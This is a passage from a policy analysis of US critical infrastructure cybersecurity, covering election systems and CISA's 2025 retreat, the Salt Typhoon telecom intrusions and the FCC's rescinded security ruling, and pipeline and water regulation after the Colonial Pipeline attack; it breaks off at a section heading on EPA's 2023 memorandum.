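Election Systems & Software (ES&S), Dominion and Hart InterCivic supplied the equipment for about nine in ten American voters when DHS designated elections as critical infrastructure. In February 2018, vendors chartered a sector council. It gave these companies, and smaller firms that sell services such as poll books and registration software, their first standing role in federal security policy. They could meet privately with their customers and CISA, and they worked with the government council and federal standards experts on cybersecurity practices for elections.

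The most public use of that position came on 12 November 2020, when leaders of the two councils issued a joint statement calling the presidential election the most secure in American history. Three of the five signatories from the vendors' side worked for makers of voting machines. The evidence supported the statement. The best-known claim of switched votes concerned Antrim County, Michigan. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that CISA's specialists found a clerk there had made a mistake when updating ballots, and that a hand count confirmed their finding. Still, the designation had created the forum in which the companies vouched for their own products alongside a federal agency.

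The designation did not change how voting machines are certified. Under a 2002 law, the EAC writes guidelines for voting systems and oversees testing against them. Certification is voluntary at the federal level, though many states have relied on it when buying machines. The EAC received two voting seats on the government council, but neither it nor CISA gained any power to require testing. The guidelines also leave out registration databases and electronic poll books, although Johnson's designation covers both and both hold data that hackers want. Vendors had no general federal duty to report breaches. At a House hearing in January 2020, the chief executives of the three big vendors said they would support requirements to disclose more about their ownership and security practices, but Congress did not pass any.

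Evidence that the vendors got rules changed in their favour comes from outside the council. Free Speech For People, an advocacy group, sued the EAC after it adopted new guidelines in 2021, alleging that the commission had met manufacturers privately before loosening a draft ban on wireless hardware. The vendors had dealt with the EAC for years before the designation, so they did not need a sector council to lobby it. The council probably raised their standing more than their influence over the guidelines.

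### Paper, scanning and federal money

Some of the security help also came before the designation. DHS officials testified that 33 state and 36 local election offices had DHS scan their internet-facing systems before election day in 2016. GAO gives the following counts for 2018 and for 2019 up to 6 November.

| CISA service | States | Local jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous scanning of internet-facing systems | 40 | 161 |
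| Assessment of network weaknesses | 26 | 20 |
| Remote testing of externally accessible systems | 4 | 44 |
| Test of susceptibility to malicious email | 10 | 5 |
| Educational posters on cybersecurity | 19 | 1,202 |

The number of states using scanning rose only from 33 to 40, since most had already signed up. The number of local offices using it more than quadrupled to 161, but that is under 2 per cent of the national total. A poster was the service that reached most local offices. These counts don't show whether offices fixed the problems that scans found.

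CISA also ran national exercises in which officials practised responding to attacks, and 47 states took part in 2019. But GAO found in February 2020 that the agency had not finished its strategy for that year's elections and had no documented plan for dealing with the problems identified in its review of 2018. One problem was that its field staff could deliver few of their services quickly on election day.

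The largest improvement was the return to paper ballots, which let officials recount an election if the software fails or someone tampers with it. Krebs put the share of votes with a paper record at about 82 per cent in 2016 and 95 per cent in 2020. CISA encouraged the change, but states and courts made the decisions. Virginia's election board withdrew approval from the state's paperless machines in September 2017, weeks after researchers broke into several models at a hacking conference. Pennsylvania told its counties in 2018 to buy machines with a paper record, and confirmed the commitment when it settled a lawsuit. In Georgia, Judge Totenberg barred the use of the old paperless machines after 2019.

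Federal grants helped to pay for this, but they too did not depend on critical infrastructure status. Congress sent the money through the EAC under the 2002 law, appropriating $380 million in 2018 and another $425 million in December 2019. These sums were small compared with the cost of new equipment. Georgia received about $10 million of the 2018 money and agreed to pay Dominion more than $100 million for its new system, so state funds covered most of the bill. Federal money had also helped to create the problem, because many states had bought their paperless machines with grants from the original 2002 programme.

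Even without the designation, states could therefore have done most of what made vote counts safer after 2016. The designation helped more with work that needs a national organiser, such as the sharing centre, the joint exercises and the handling of the Georgia report. This work also depended on federal staff and an annual budget.

### The withdrawal of 2025

CISA's work on false claims about elections gave its opponents their main argument for cutting it. In 2020 the agency ran a "Rumor Control" website that rebutted stories of fraud, including several spread by Trump and his supporters. Trump fired Krebs soon after the joint statement. Over the following years, Republicans accused CISA of overstepping its role by coordinating with state officials and social media companies on misinformation. A CISA spokesman told Votebeat that under President Biden the agency had taken on "electioneering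 and censorship" outside its legal authority.

From February 2025 DHS's new leadership put staff who worked on elections or disinformation on leave and froze CISA's other election security work, including its assessments of local offices and its threat briefings. Within weeks CISA also halted about $10 million a year in funding for the election sharing centre and its counterpart for state and local governments. ProPublica found that DHS eventually fired or transferred all of the roughly three dozen employees who specialised in elections. CBS News reported that Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, compared the cuts to closing the federal weather agency before hurricane season.

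The election centre survived as a membership body that charges fees, which excludes offices that cannot pay. Paul Lux, who chairs it and runs elections in Okaloosa County, Florida, told Votebeat that he hoped to make arrangements for smaller jurisdictions. In November 2025, for the first time in years, CISA did not open its election day situation room. The centre's funding was still in dispute in September 2026. Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Joseph Morelle, the senior Democrats on the committees that oversee elections, wrote to DHS about the gap, according to NPR's *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms* (2026).

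Companies and local officials also became less willing to share information with the federal government. Three election technology companies told Votebeat that they had pulled back from sharing sensitive material with CISA, and none would speak publicly for fear of reprisal. Some companies feared that politically motivated officials would expose their weaknesses or use them against the companies. Crane, who now runs the association of Colorado's county clerks, asked, "Why would a vendor ever share a vulnerability?" In NPR's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026), local officials of both parties said they were keeping voter data and security information from the federal government. The protected information programme still limited what officials could do with submissions, but this did not reassure people who distrusted the agency holding them.

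One episode suggests that the distrust was reasonable. In 2025 political appointees at DHS asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it and report the findings so that the results could go to the White House, according to Mannix and Clark's *Trump Appointees Asked a Federal Cybersecurity Agency to Secretly Acquire a Voting Machine* (2026). Their account rests on two former administration officials. Raw Story's fuller text of the investigation, *Officials fear cybersecurity agency meant to protect US elections compromised by Trump* (2026), adds that the appointees told CISA not to alert the manufacturer if it found flaws, contrary to the agency's normal practice. CISA's staff repeatedly said they could not do it, partly because the people with the necessary skills had just lost their jobs, and the appointees eventually gave up.

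### What states bought instead

States replaced the federal services unevenly. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, said in August 2026 that his office expected to spend about $250,000 on private penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system (ABC News, *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes*, 2026). Pennsylvania paid companies and nonprofits for scans and assessments. California's election offices turned to state agencies, and much of Georgia's testing runs through its emergency management agency. West Virginia hired a CISA election adviser who was leaving the agency. Its Republican secretary of state, Kris Warner, said CISA had continued to review his public websites for free, and that he saw the agency "as a resource and not as a service provider".

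A replacement for the network was harder to buy. After Iranian hackers defaced Arizona's online candidate portal in 2025, Fontes built what he called a loose and often informal system for exchanging information with other states, state police and intelligence agencies. He told CyberScoop's Johnson (2026), in *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*, that it was nowhere near as robust as a federal one would be. Simon similarly complained in NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* that services provided by both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration were gone.

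Small counties had the least to spend. In Nextgov/FCW's *Federal drawdown of election support 'destroyed' ongoing relationships, experts say* (2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center said 75 per cent of state and local election officials surveyed reported that their governments had not provided enough resources to fill the gap. The officials have an interest in asking for money, but examples from individual states also suggest a shortfall. Ryan Macias, an election security expert who has worked for CISA as a contractor, was more hopeful, telling Votebeat that many offices had absorbed years of basic security training and could carry on by themselves.

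### The designation as a claim to federal authority

Although the services shrank, DHS does not appear to have rescinded the designation, and it still assigns an assistant secretary, David Harvilicz, to oversee the security of election infrastructure. The administration has also used the designation in a way that state officials feared in 2017.

On 25 March 2025 Trump signed *Executive Order 14248*, which sought more federal control over voter registration and voting. Section 6 directs the attorney general and the homeland security secretary to prevent non-citizens from taking any part in running federal elections, "so long as" DHS maintains the designation of election infrastructure as critical. It also directs the secretary, as head of the sector's lead agency, to assess the security of every voting and registration system that connects to the internet.

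Section 6 of the order has weak legal support. It limits officials to actions permitted by the 2001 critical infrastructure statute and other laws. The statute defines critical infrastructure and states policy, but it grants no power over anyone's staff. A lead agency can assess risks, but the designation does not let it compel a county to open its systems. Judges blocked key parts of the order, according to ProPublica, though the best-known rulings concerned proof of citizenship and ballot deadlines, not this section. The order's instructions to the EAC to rewrite its guidelines and re-certify voting machines rested on the 2002 law and did not require the designation.

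ProPublica reported that Harvilicz and a small group of other DHS appointees nevertheless began meeting in late summer 2025 to look for federal powers they could use to carry out the order. A DHS spokesperson denied that they were trying to give Trump an advantage and said staff were focused on keeping elections "safe, secure, and free".

The administration's strongest pressure on states came through tools other than the designation. In July 2026 the White House fired the EAC's two Democratic commissioners, and the Justice Department warned all 50 states that it would prosecute officials who knowingly kept non-citizens on the rolls. In *Despite President Trump's Claims of Foreign Election Interference*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Herman (2026) argued that the Constitution gives a president no basis for taking control of elections by declaring an emergency.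 The designation does not provide one either, but it gave the administration a stated reason to be involved and an agency with years of contacts and knowledge of where election systems were weak.

### The 2026 midterms

CISA released a 13-page security plan for election infrastructure on 24 September 2026, 40 days before the midterms. DHS had promised the plan for mid-August. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the department would implement it in full (Swenson, 2026, *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms*). The plan lists threats such as software flaws, hacks of registration databases, insiders and bomb threats, along with services that CISA would offer. ABC News reported that it does not mention any specific threat in 2026 from Russia, Iran or China.

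DHS also claims in the plan to have "consistently supported" CISA's services to election officials, but many of those officials dispute this. Several secretaries of state said that penetration tests and live exercises had not been available to them that year. In a ProPublica investigation that Raw Story reprinted, Macias said the agency had been "literally nonexistent" in election work until mid-September. Arizona still planned to accept federal help on election day, according to DiMolfetta's *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (2026). On the eve of the vote, however, the New York Times expected CISA to be largely absent, as quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

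Election day on 3 November was mostly routine. Bad weather closed a handful of polling places, and administrative mistakes caused trouble in Milwaukee and in Leavenworth County, Kansas (Huseman, 2026, *After months of anxiety over Trump administration's tactics, voting runs smoothly*). A bomb threat briefly forced voters outdoors at an Ohio polling place. One election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services, and a state office saw five spikes in traffic to its ballot drop box locator (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services*). By 9:30 that evening, analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation.

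The federal confrontation that many officials had prepared for did not happen either. Fifield and Elkind (2026), in *Voting Experts Feared "Chaos" on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized*, reported that before the vote the administration had threatened to prosecute election officials, send agents to the polls and seize voting machines. Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump's midterm threats never fully materialized*, considered whether the courts, the officials' preparations or the size of the Republican defeat explained the calm.

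A quiet election day is weak evidence that CISA's services had been unnecessary. States had paid for some replacements, offices still had the habits and equipment of earlier years, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how hard foreign hackers tried. But it is evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts of what would follow the cuts. Verified Voting's *Election Integrity Expert Credits Advance Election Preparation Safeguards for Smooth Midterm Elections* (2026) attributes the result to preparation, which fits what happened in Westchester County, New York. A programming error disrupted the count across the county, but voters kept casting ballots, and officials could count them afterwards because New York votes on paper.

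Equipment problems in New York and Florida set off unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*. In 2020, CISA answered such claims on its website within hours or days, but in 2026 that job fell mostly to state and county officials.

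## Telecommunications: a partnership without binding security rules

Unlike state election officials, who had to build a relationship with federal security agencies almost from nothing after 2017, telephone companies already had one. In 1982 President Reagan created the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, through which senior executives advise the president on keeping communications working in a crisis. Two years later companies and the government opened a joint coordinating centre, now part of CISA. The industry is therefore a good test of whether long cooperation is enough to make a sector secure.

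### Councils, a sharing centre and a regulator

The communications sector includes broadcast, cable, satellite, wireless and wired networks, most of them privately owned. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2021), the companies' sector council works with a government council that CISA chairs. The sector's information-sharing centre had about 80 members and exchanged public, protected and classified information with CISA's coordinating centre. DHS's plan for the sector relies mainly on voluntary collaboration to improve security. CISA is the lead agency, but it cannot set security rules for carriers.

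The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, can make binding security rules where a statute gives it authority, and it can penalise companies that break them. It also takes part in the partnership by sitting on the government council and running its own advisory council, where carriers help write voluntary best practices.

The partnership has a good record of restoring service. In December 2020 a bomb in Nashville damaged more than 40 buildings and destroyed the power supply to a communications facility. CISA worked with the police to get company staff into the building, and service was fully back within a few days. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, CISA helped carriers find generators and diesel.

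Carriers share the government's interest in keeping networks running, because they lose money and customers during an outage. They have much less reason to spend money on preventing spying, because a carrier may not notice any loss when someone secretly copies its customers' data. Official planning also focused more on outages. In 2021 CISA still relied on a 2012 risk assessment in which DHS expected most cyber threats to interrupt service only locally or regionally. The assessment listed the theft of confidential information as just one of many possibilities.

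### Salt Typhoon

News reports in September 2024 revealed that hackers backed by the Chinese government, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into American carriers. The campaign affected at least eight American communications companies according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), and at least nine according to Montgomery, who told Congress that nobody had confirmed the full number. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts the figure in the hundreds, which probably includes victims abroad, since the campaign reached dozens of countries.

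The hackers took phone records and recordings of calls between senior US officials, and got into the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. Their targets included the phones of leading politicians, among them Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, according to Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026). Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said the hackers went undetected "for months or even years" (*Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson*, 2026).

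The FCC found that the intruders had used publicly known weaknesses in network equipment and other avoidable flaws. Montgomery pointed out that the equipment was American-made, so the government's long campaign to remove Chinese hardware from US networks would not have kept them out.

Nobody has shown that the hackers are gone. CISA warned in early 2025 that it had no confirmation of their full removal, and in 2026 the FBI described the threat as "still very, very much ongoing". *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that officials were repeating that warning in September. A House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data centre space and network links in the United States despite federal crackdowns. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026)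 reports that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

T-Mobile had the same designation and the same channels to government as AT&T and Verizon, but it came out of the campaign better. After months of searching for suspicious activity, its cybersecurity chief and three colleagues found a compromised system at a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut its cable. SC Media credits this early detection with largely sparing the company a widespread breach. The account is favourable to T-Mobile, whose security practices were not exemplary. Washington State sued the company in January 2025, alleging that it had managed cybersecurity risk inadequately. If the account is right, T-Mobile's own effort made more difference than anything it shared with the rest of the sector.

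The partnership did help once the intrusions were known, although by then the theft had already happened. According to the carriers' trade associations, some companies quickly passed technical signs of the attack to federal investigators, who then helped other carriers remove the hackers. The agencies also published guidance on how to find them.

### What CISA knew about its own work

GAO had examined CISA's support for the sector in 2021, about three years before the intrusions became public. CISA collected feedback from companies through surveys, working groups and meetings, but it had not analysed it to see whether its services were useful, and it did not know which companies benefited most. One industry organisation told GAO that small firms often missed out because they could not spare staff for coordination and information sharing. CISA officials, like those at other lead agencies,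 partly blamed the reliance on voluntary information.

The sector's plan dated from 2015, although DHS guidance called for an update every four years. Officials told GAO that most of it was still valid but agreed that parts were out of date. DHS promised to fix both problems by the end of September 2022.

CISA missed the deadline by years, giving GAO a revised plan in September 2025 after waiting for the White House to finish NSM-22. In April 2026, Montgomery could not find the new plan online and asked what use it was if companies could not easily find it. In August 2026, CISA documented how it measures its support, and GAO closed the last of its recommendations.

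The new measures mostly track satisfaction. CISA surveys companies on the value, quality and timeliness of its products, and combines the answers with comments from meetings and briefings. This should help it drop services companies don't want, but DHS had also suggested, in its risk framework, measuring how far security work reduces risk.

### The study CISA withheld

CISA had also commissioned outside experts to study weaknesses in the telephone network. They finished the study in June 2022, more than two years before the public learned of Salt Typhoon. They found "major structural vulnerabilities", called the situation "perilous" and warned that outsiders could easily compromise US networks from anywhere in the world.

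The study was unclassified, but CISA marked it for official use only. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, began asking for its release in July 2022. Wyden wrote in *Objection to Proceeding to the Nomination of Sean Plankey*, his explanation for blocking the nominee to run CISA, that the agency let his staff read the study at its office in autumn 2023. The Senate passed his bill to require publication. In July 2025 CISA told Defense One (2025) that it intended to release the study "with proper clearance", but it did not do so.

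The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, filed a public records request in 2024 and then sued. It published the study, *U.S. Telecommunications Security 2022*, on 19 November 2026. EPIC says the study covers flaws in the signalling protocols that phone networks use and recommends ways to secure them.

Wyden probably overstates the case when he argues that publication in 2022 would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get into US networks through the flaw described in the study, though one said it had helped them at an early stage. Congress has also passed no such standards since the hacks, which were far more alarming than a technical report. The better complaint is that CISA kept carriers' customers and most of Congress from knowing about a danger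 that its own experts thought few people understood. CISA may have had reason to withhold some technical details, but it is harder to see why the whole document had to stay private for four years, especially as the agency eventually had to release it under ordinary public records law.

A second inquiry was never finished. Under President Biden, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts that had earlier reported on a breach at Microsoft, began investigating Salt Typhoon. The Trump administration disbanded the board in early 2025, around the time DHS ended CIPAC. The agencies' guidance already covered the hackers' tactics, but the board could have explained why carriers had left known weaknesses open and who had decided not to fix them. Thompson said its closure left Congress and the public "largely in the dark" about how the breach occurred.

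### The FCC's rule and its reversal

The FCC took the only step towards a general security duty for carriers. On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, it adopted two measures. One was a declaratory ruling, which gives an agency's interpretation of existing law, on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994. The act requires carriers to be able to carry out lawful wiretaps, and section 105 requires them to ensure that interceptions within their "switching premises" take place only with legal authority. The FCC reasoned that carriers must therefore keep out anyone without that authority, including hackers.

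The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC said carriers were unlikely to meet the duty without basic precautions, such as changing default passwords, limiting staff access by role and requiring a second proof of identity at login. It said failing to fix known vulnerabilities would also appear to fall short.

The other measure was a proposal for detailed rules that would have required a much wider group, including every broadcasting station, cable system and satellite provider, to write and follow plans for managing cybersecurity and supply chain risks.

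Three trade associations for wireless, cable and broadband companies asked the FCC in February to rescind the ruling. EPIC opposed the request. In October the associations wrote again, listing steps carriers had taken since Salt Typhoon, such as fixing vulnerabilities faster, reviewing remote access and searching harder for intruders. They promised to share more information, and leading carriers committed to a new information-sharing centre. The partnership had become one of the industry's main arguments against binding rules, and the associations cited the existing information-sharing centre and the FCC's advisory council as evidence that cooperation worked.

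On 20 November 2025 the FCC voted 2–1 to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposal. The majority gave these legal reasons:

- The FCC can enforce the 1994 law only through rules it has adopted, and only courts can enforce the statute directly.
- Section 105 covers a carrier's switching premises, but the ruling extended the duty to its entire network.
- Courts have generally read "interception" to mean capturing communications as they travel, so the section does not protect stored data.

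The majority also called the ruling vague and objected that it applied the same duty to every carrier regardless of size or risk. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the associations said carriers needed to keep the "agility" to deal with changing threats. FCC chairman Brendan Carr added that unnamed cyber officials from the Biden administration had thought the ruling would be counterproductive.

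The FCC had read the law as requiring carriers to prevent every unauthorised interception. A carrier that reported a break-in would therefore have come close to admitting a violation, and it might have consulted its lawyers before telling the FBI.

The claim that the ruling did not fit the threat is weaker. The FCC said the hackers used publicly known weaknesses, and the ruling directed carriers to fix those. The FCC also listed faster fixes first among the voluntary measures it praised. Both sides largely agreed on what carriers should do but disagreed about whether the government should require it.

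Commissioner Anna Gomez, who dissented, argued that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop state-backed hackers. She read section 105 as giving carriers a security duty that the FCC could implement. The majority had pointed out that carriers already answer to securities regulators, state laws and other FCC rules, but Gomez replied that none of these had dealt with the weaknesses Salt Typhoon used. Senator Ron Wyden's office blames the theft on carriers that neglected security updates and on agencies that failed to hold them accountable.

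### Capture, law or preference

The legal objection about switching premises looks serious, and the legal explanation accounts for why the FCC rescinded the ruling, but not for why it also withdrew the proposal. In the same order, the FCC said that the proper way to implement the 1994 law was to make rules after public comment. The proposal would have started that process, but the FCC withdrew it before any comment period had begun, calling it unnecessary rather than unlawful. Gomez had suggested a bipartisan rulemaking to refine the requirements, and the majority declined.

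A preference for cooperation explains more of the FCC's refusal than the associations' petition does. Carr had already dissented in January 2025, a month before they filed it, so they did not need to persuade him. But he did not oppose all binding rules. In August 2025 the FCC required operators of submarine cables to create and implement plans for managing cybersecurity risk, much like the plans it later refused to require of carriers on land. It said that its authority over cables was clear and that it had taken public comment first.

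Capture is hard to rule out because the FCC took the companies' word on the most important fact, whether carriers had improved. Agreement with an industry does not by itself show capture, but the FCC's evidence of improvement came almost entirely from the letter that the associations' lawyers had sent five weeks before the vote. The FCC attributes many of the improvements to "some" carriers, acting "where practical and commensurate with the risk". It does not report checking any of the improvements, and it set no deadline for the commitments and no penalty for breaking them.

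FCC inspections of the carriers' networks would help settle the question. If the FCC found that the carriers had done the work they promised, its trust in cooperation would look reasonable. If it found widespread failures and still made no rule, regulatory capture would become the more likely explanation. Accounts from the officials Carr mentioned would also help, since security agencies that feared losing the carriers' cooperation would have had their own reasons to oppose the ruling. If the law were the main obstacle, the FCC would probably ask Congress for clearer powers.

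Congress has not been eager to impose binding security rules on carriers. In November 2025, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner urged the administration to call for mandatory minimum standards from the FCC. By September 2026, Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, was sponsoring a voluntary alternative with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee. Under their bill, a group of carriers, suppliers, experts and agencies would write best practices within 18 months and review them every two years or after a major incident. Cruz contrasted this approach with "rigid federal mandates that quickly become outdated", Starks reported.

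The bill would also let carriers seek certification from independent assessors. Certification would be voluntary, but the number of carriers that applied and the number that passed would give outsiders some evidence that does not come from the carriers' lawyers.

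## Pipelines and drinking water: status first, rules later or never

The FCC gave doubtful legal authority as one reason for dropping its security duty for phone carriers. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), by contrast, had clear authority to regulate pipeline security. Congress made it responsible for security across all transport in 2001, with power to issue regulations, and in 2007 told it to regulate pipeline security if it judged that rules were needed. TSA relied on voluntary guidance until 2021, when a cyberattack shut the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the lead agency for water, also depended mostly on guidance. When it tried to require more in 2023, states and water associations sued and it gave up.

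### Two decades of pipeline guidelines

More than 3,000 companies operate pipelines in the United States, but TSA officials estimate that the 100 most critical systems carry about 85 per cent of the energy. TSA published security guidelines in 2011 and revised them in March 2018. Its staff visited companies to review their policies and inspected individual sites. Companies could refuse these reviews, though TSA said none had. They faced no penalty for ignoring the advice.

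The official who ran the programme from 2002 to 2016 defended this approach in *Colonial hack exposed government's light-touch oversight of pipeline cybersecurity* (2021), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by Stars and Stripes. He said that if TSA wanted a company to do something differently, it could have the change "the next day with one phone call". The industry agreed that rules were unnecessary, arguing that companies had already put effective programmes in place voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Security*.

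This approach needed people at TSA who knew what to ask for, and for years TSA had very few. GAO reported in December 2018 that the pipeline branch had 14 staff in fiscal year 2013, one in 2014 after a reorganisation, and six from 2015 onwards. The branch's former head told the Post that he had tried to hire a couple of cybersecurity specialists in 2008 but never got them. TSA carried out no corporate reviews in fiscal year 2014. The number had recovered to 23 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2018, but six of the ten operators GAO interviewed said that TSA's cybersecurity expertise might limit what its reviews could assess.

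GAO also found that TSA had gone five years without tracking whether companies acted on its recommendations. TSA last ranked the 100 systems by risk in 2014, using 2010 figures for how much each one carried. The ranking did not include how vulnerable each system was to a cyberattack.

Companies decided for themselves which of their sites were critical, and TSA relied on their lists to choose sites for its critical facility inspections. Operators of at least 34 of the top 100 systems had listed none. TSA officials said these companies had enough spare capacity to lose any one site without interrupting service. That may be true of some, but GAO thought TSA's vague criteria were partly to blame, and three of the ten operators said some companies might be taking advantage of the vagueness. One trade association worked with TSA on clearer guidance, but TSA officials acknowledged that it might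 go only to the association's members, leaving other companies with the vague criteria.

The partnership was better at circulating information. All ten operators told GAO they received security information from federal agencies, and TSA's intelligence office briefed the industry every quarter. The operators also said they had followed the parts of the guidelines they considered applicable, and five rated the guidelines at least somewhat effective. But TSA knew so little about what companies did with its advice that it had no good way to check these accounts. It told senators that 80 per cent of the operators reviewed in fiscal year 2018 complied with the voluntary standards, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee. A consultant told the Post that the reviews were easy to pass because the assessors accepted general answers without following up.

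DHS accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations but called the finding of "significant weaknesses" an unfortunate mischaracterisation, according to E&E News' *TSA's oversight isn't ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*. Five gas trade associations, as the Natural Gas Council, also questioned the finding, arguing in the Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report calls for reforms in TSA's pipeline security program* (2018) that performance-based guidelines let companies stay ahead of new threats.

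TSA and CISA introduced a more demanding check that same month. In a "validated architecture design review", specialists visit a company, examine its systems and write a detailed report on their weaknesses. Companies could decline this review too.

### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline moves petrol, diesel and jet fuel through 5,500 miles of pipe from the Gulf Coast to the north-east. TSA asked it to undergo a design review in 2020 and again in March 2021, when they tentatively discussed a date in mid-May. Colonial had not yet agreed to one, citing the pandemic and a move to new headquarters.

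On 7 May 2021 the company found that DarkSide, a Russia-based criminal group, had locked some of its business computers and was demanding a ransom. The company had no evidence that the group had reached the systems that control the flow of fuel, but it shut the whole pipeline to protect those systems. The shutdown lasted about a week and caused fuel shortages along the East Coast.

Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told Congress that the hackers had used an old remote-access account that required only a password. He denied that the company had deliberately avoided TSA and said it had now confirmed a review for late July, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The missing review, which critics have treated as proof that the voluntary system failed, shows how easily a company could put TSA off, but a review might not have found that account. Colonial said it had hired four independent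 firms to assess its cybersecurity over the previous four years and had raised its technology spending by about half, yet it left the account open.

Voluntary information sharing also had limits in an emergency. Colonial called the FBI on the day of the attack and paid a $4.4 million ransom the same day. Representative Yvette Clarke said a company official had in effect told her that Colonial consulted no federal agency before paying. She thought the FBI might have been able to do more to track the criminals if it had known the company was negotiating with them.

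### The directives of 2021

TSA used an emergency power to issue binding rules within three weeks. The statute, quoted in TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D*, lets the agency's head issue a security directive immediately, "without providing notice or an opportunity for comment". The directives apply only to owners of pipelines that TSA identifies as critical.

The directive of 27 May 2021 made each company name a cybersecurity coordinator and report incidents to CISA. Companies also had 30 days to compare their practices with TSA's voluntary guidelines, identify gaps and plan how to close them, according to Fortune (2021).

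A tougher directive followed on 20 July. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022), it ordered companies to take specific measures against ransomware and other known threats, prepare a contingency and recovery plan, and have the design of their cybersecurity reviewed. Colonial had been able to postpone such a review for a year.

TSA did not publish the measures. It classed them as Sensitive Security Information, a legal category that exempts details of transport security from public records requests. The secrecy had some justification, because a list of required defences could help an attacker guess what companies had not yet installed. But it also prevented the public from knowing what pipeline companies now had to do, and outside experts from judging whether the measures were sensible.

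The main trade associations objected from the start that TSA had not consulted operators properly. They said the measures were too prescriptive and ignored differences between companies' systems, which could cause operational problems. The July directive let companies ask to use alternatives, and TSA received more than 380 requests, although by Fortune's count it dealt with only about 100 companies. The number of requests supports the complaint that the measures fitted badly. However, TSA also reported that no company had notified it of a disruption caused by the directive.

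TSA gave ground the following year. In May 2022 it extended the deadline for reporting incidents to 24 hours and narrowed the definition of an incident. On 21 July 2022 it reissued the tougher directive in a form that sets outcomes and leaves each company to propose how to reach them, in a plan that TSA must approve. Companies must:

- separate business networks from the systems that run the pipeline, through network segmentation;
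- keep unauthorised people out of critical systems;
- monitor continuously for intruders;
- install software fixes promptly;
- maintain a plan for responding to incidents;
- test and audit their own defences.

The industry did not write these requirements and could not make TSA withdraw them, but it won the flexible approach its associations had long preferred. Whether this weakened the rules depends on how much TSA demands before it approves a plan. The plans remain confidential, so outsiders cannot check this, but with the rewrite TSA stopped treating the directive itself as secret. Anyone can now read its requirements in *Renewal with revision to the Security Directive (SD) Pipeline-2021-02 series* (2024).

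### A permanent rule that has not arrived

Each directive lasts a year, so TSA has to keep renewing them. On 7 November 2024 it proposed a permanent replacement, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*. The rule would cover 115 pipeline facilities and systems, as well as railways, public transport agencies and some bus companies. Pipeline owners would evaluate their security every year, keep an operational plan that TSA has approved, and have independent assessors check it. TSA estimated the cost at about $2.14 billion over ten years for all the industries covered.

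Companies influenced the proposal before it appeared. TSA's head of surface transport policy said companies' worries about how the government handles sensitive information had shaped what they would have to submit, according to Livesay (2024), in *Proposed cyber rule for pipeline, rail entities responds to industry concerns*. The concern is reasonable, since a file of every major pipeline's weaknesses would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service. But accommodating it leaves TSA with less evidence on file if it later wants to show that a company broke the rules.

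Comments closed in February 2025, and TSA had still not finished the rule in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), which suggests that President Trump's order to cut regulation could delay the rule or reduce its scope. The directives remain binding, and critical pipelines must still submit their plans for approval, according to a notice summarised in PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026). More than five years after Colonial, TSA is still regulating pipelines under these temporary emergency directives. A future administration could let them expire, whereas repealing a finished rule would normally require public notice and a chance to comment.

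### Drinking water after the 2018 act

Water systems are much harder to regulate than pipelines. The country has about 50,000 community water systems, the utilities that supply homes all year round, and about four in five serve no more than 3,300 people. Many belong to towns or rural districts with only one or two operators.

America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computers and automated controls, and to write an emergency plan. They must repeat this work every five years. Smaller systems are exempt. The first assessments were due between March 2020, for the largest utilities, and June 2021, for the smallest ones covered. A 2002 law had required utilities to send their assessments to EPA, but under the 2018 law they keep the assessments and send only a certificate that they have done the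 work. The change lowered the risk that someone would steal records of many utilities' weaknesses from EPA, but it also meant that EPA could not tell a careful assessment from a careless one without visiting the utility.

### EPA's 2023 memorandum

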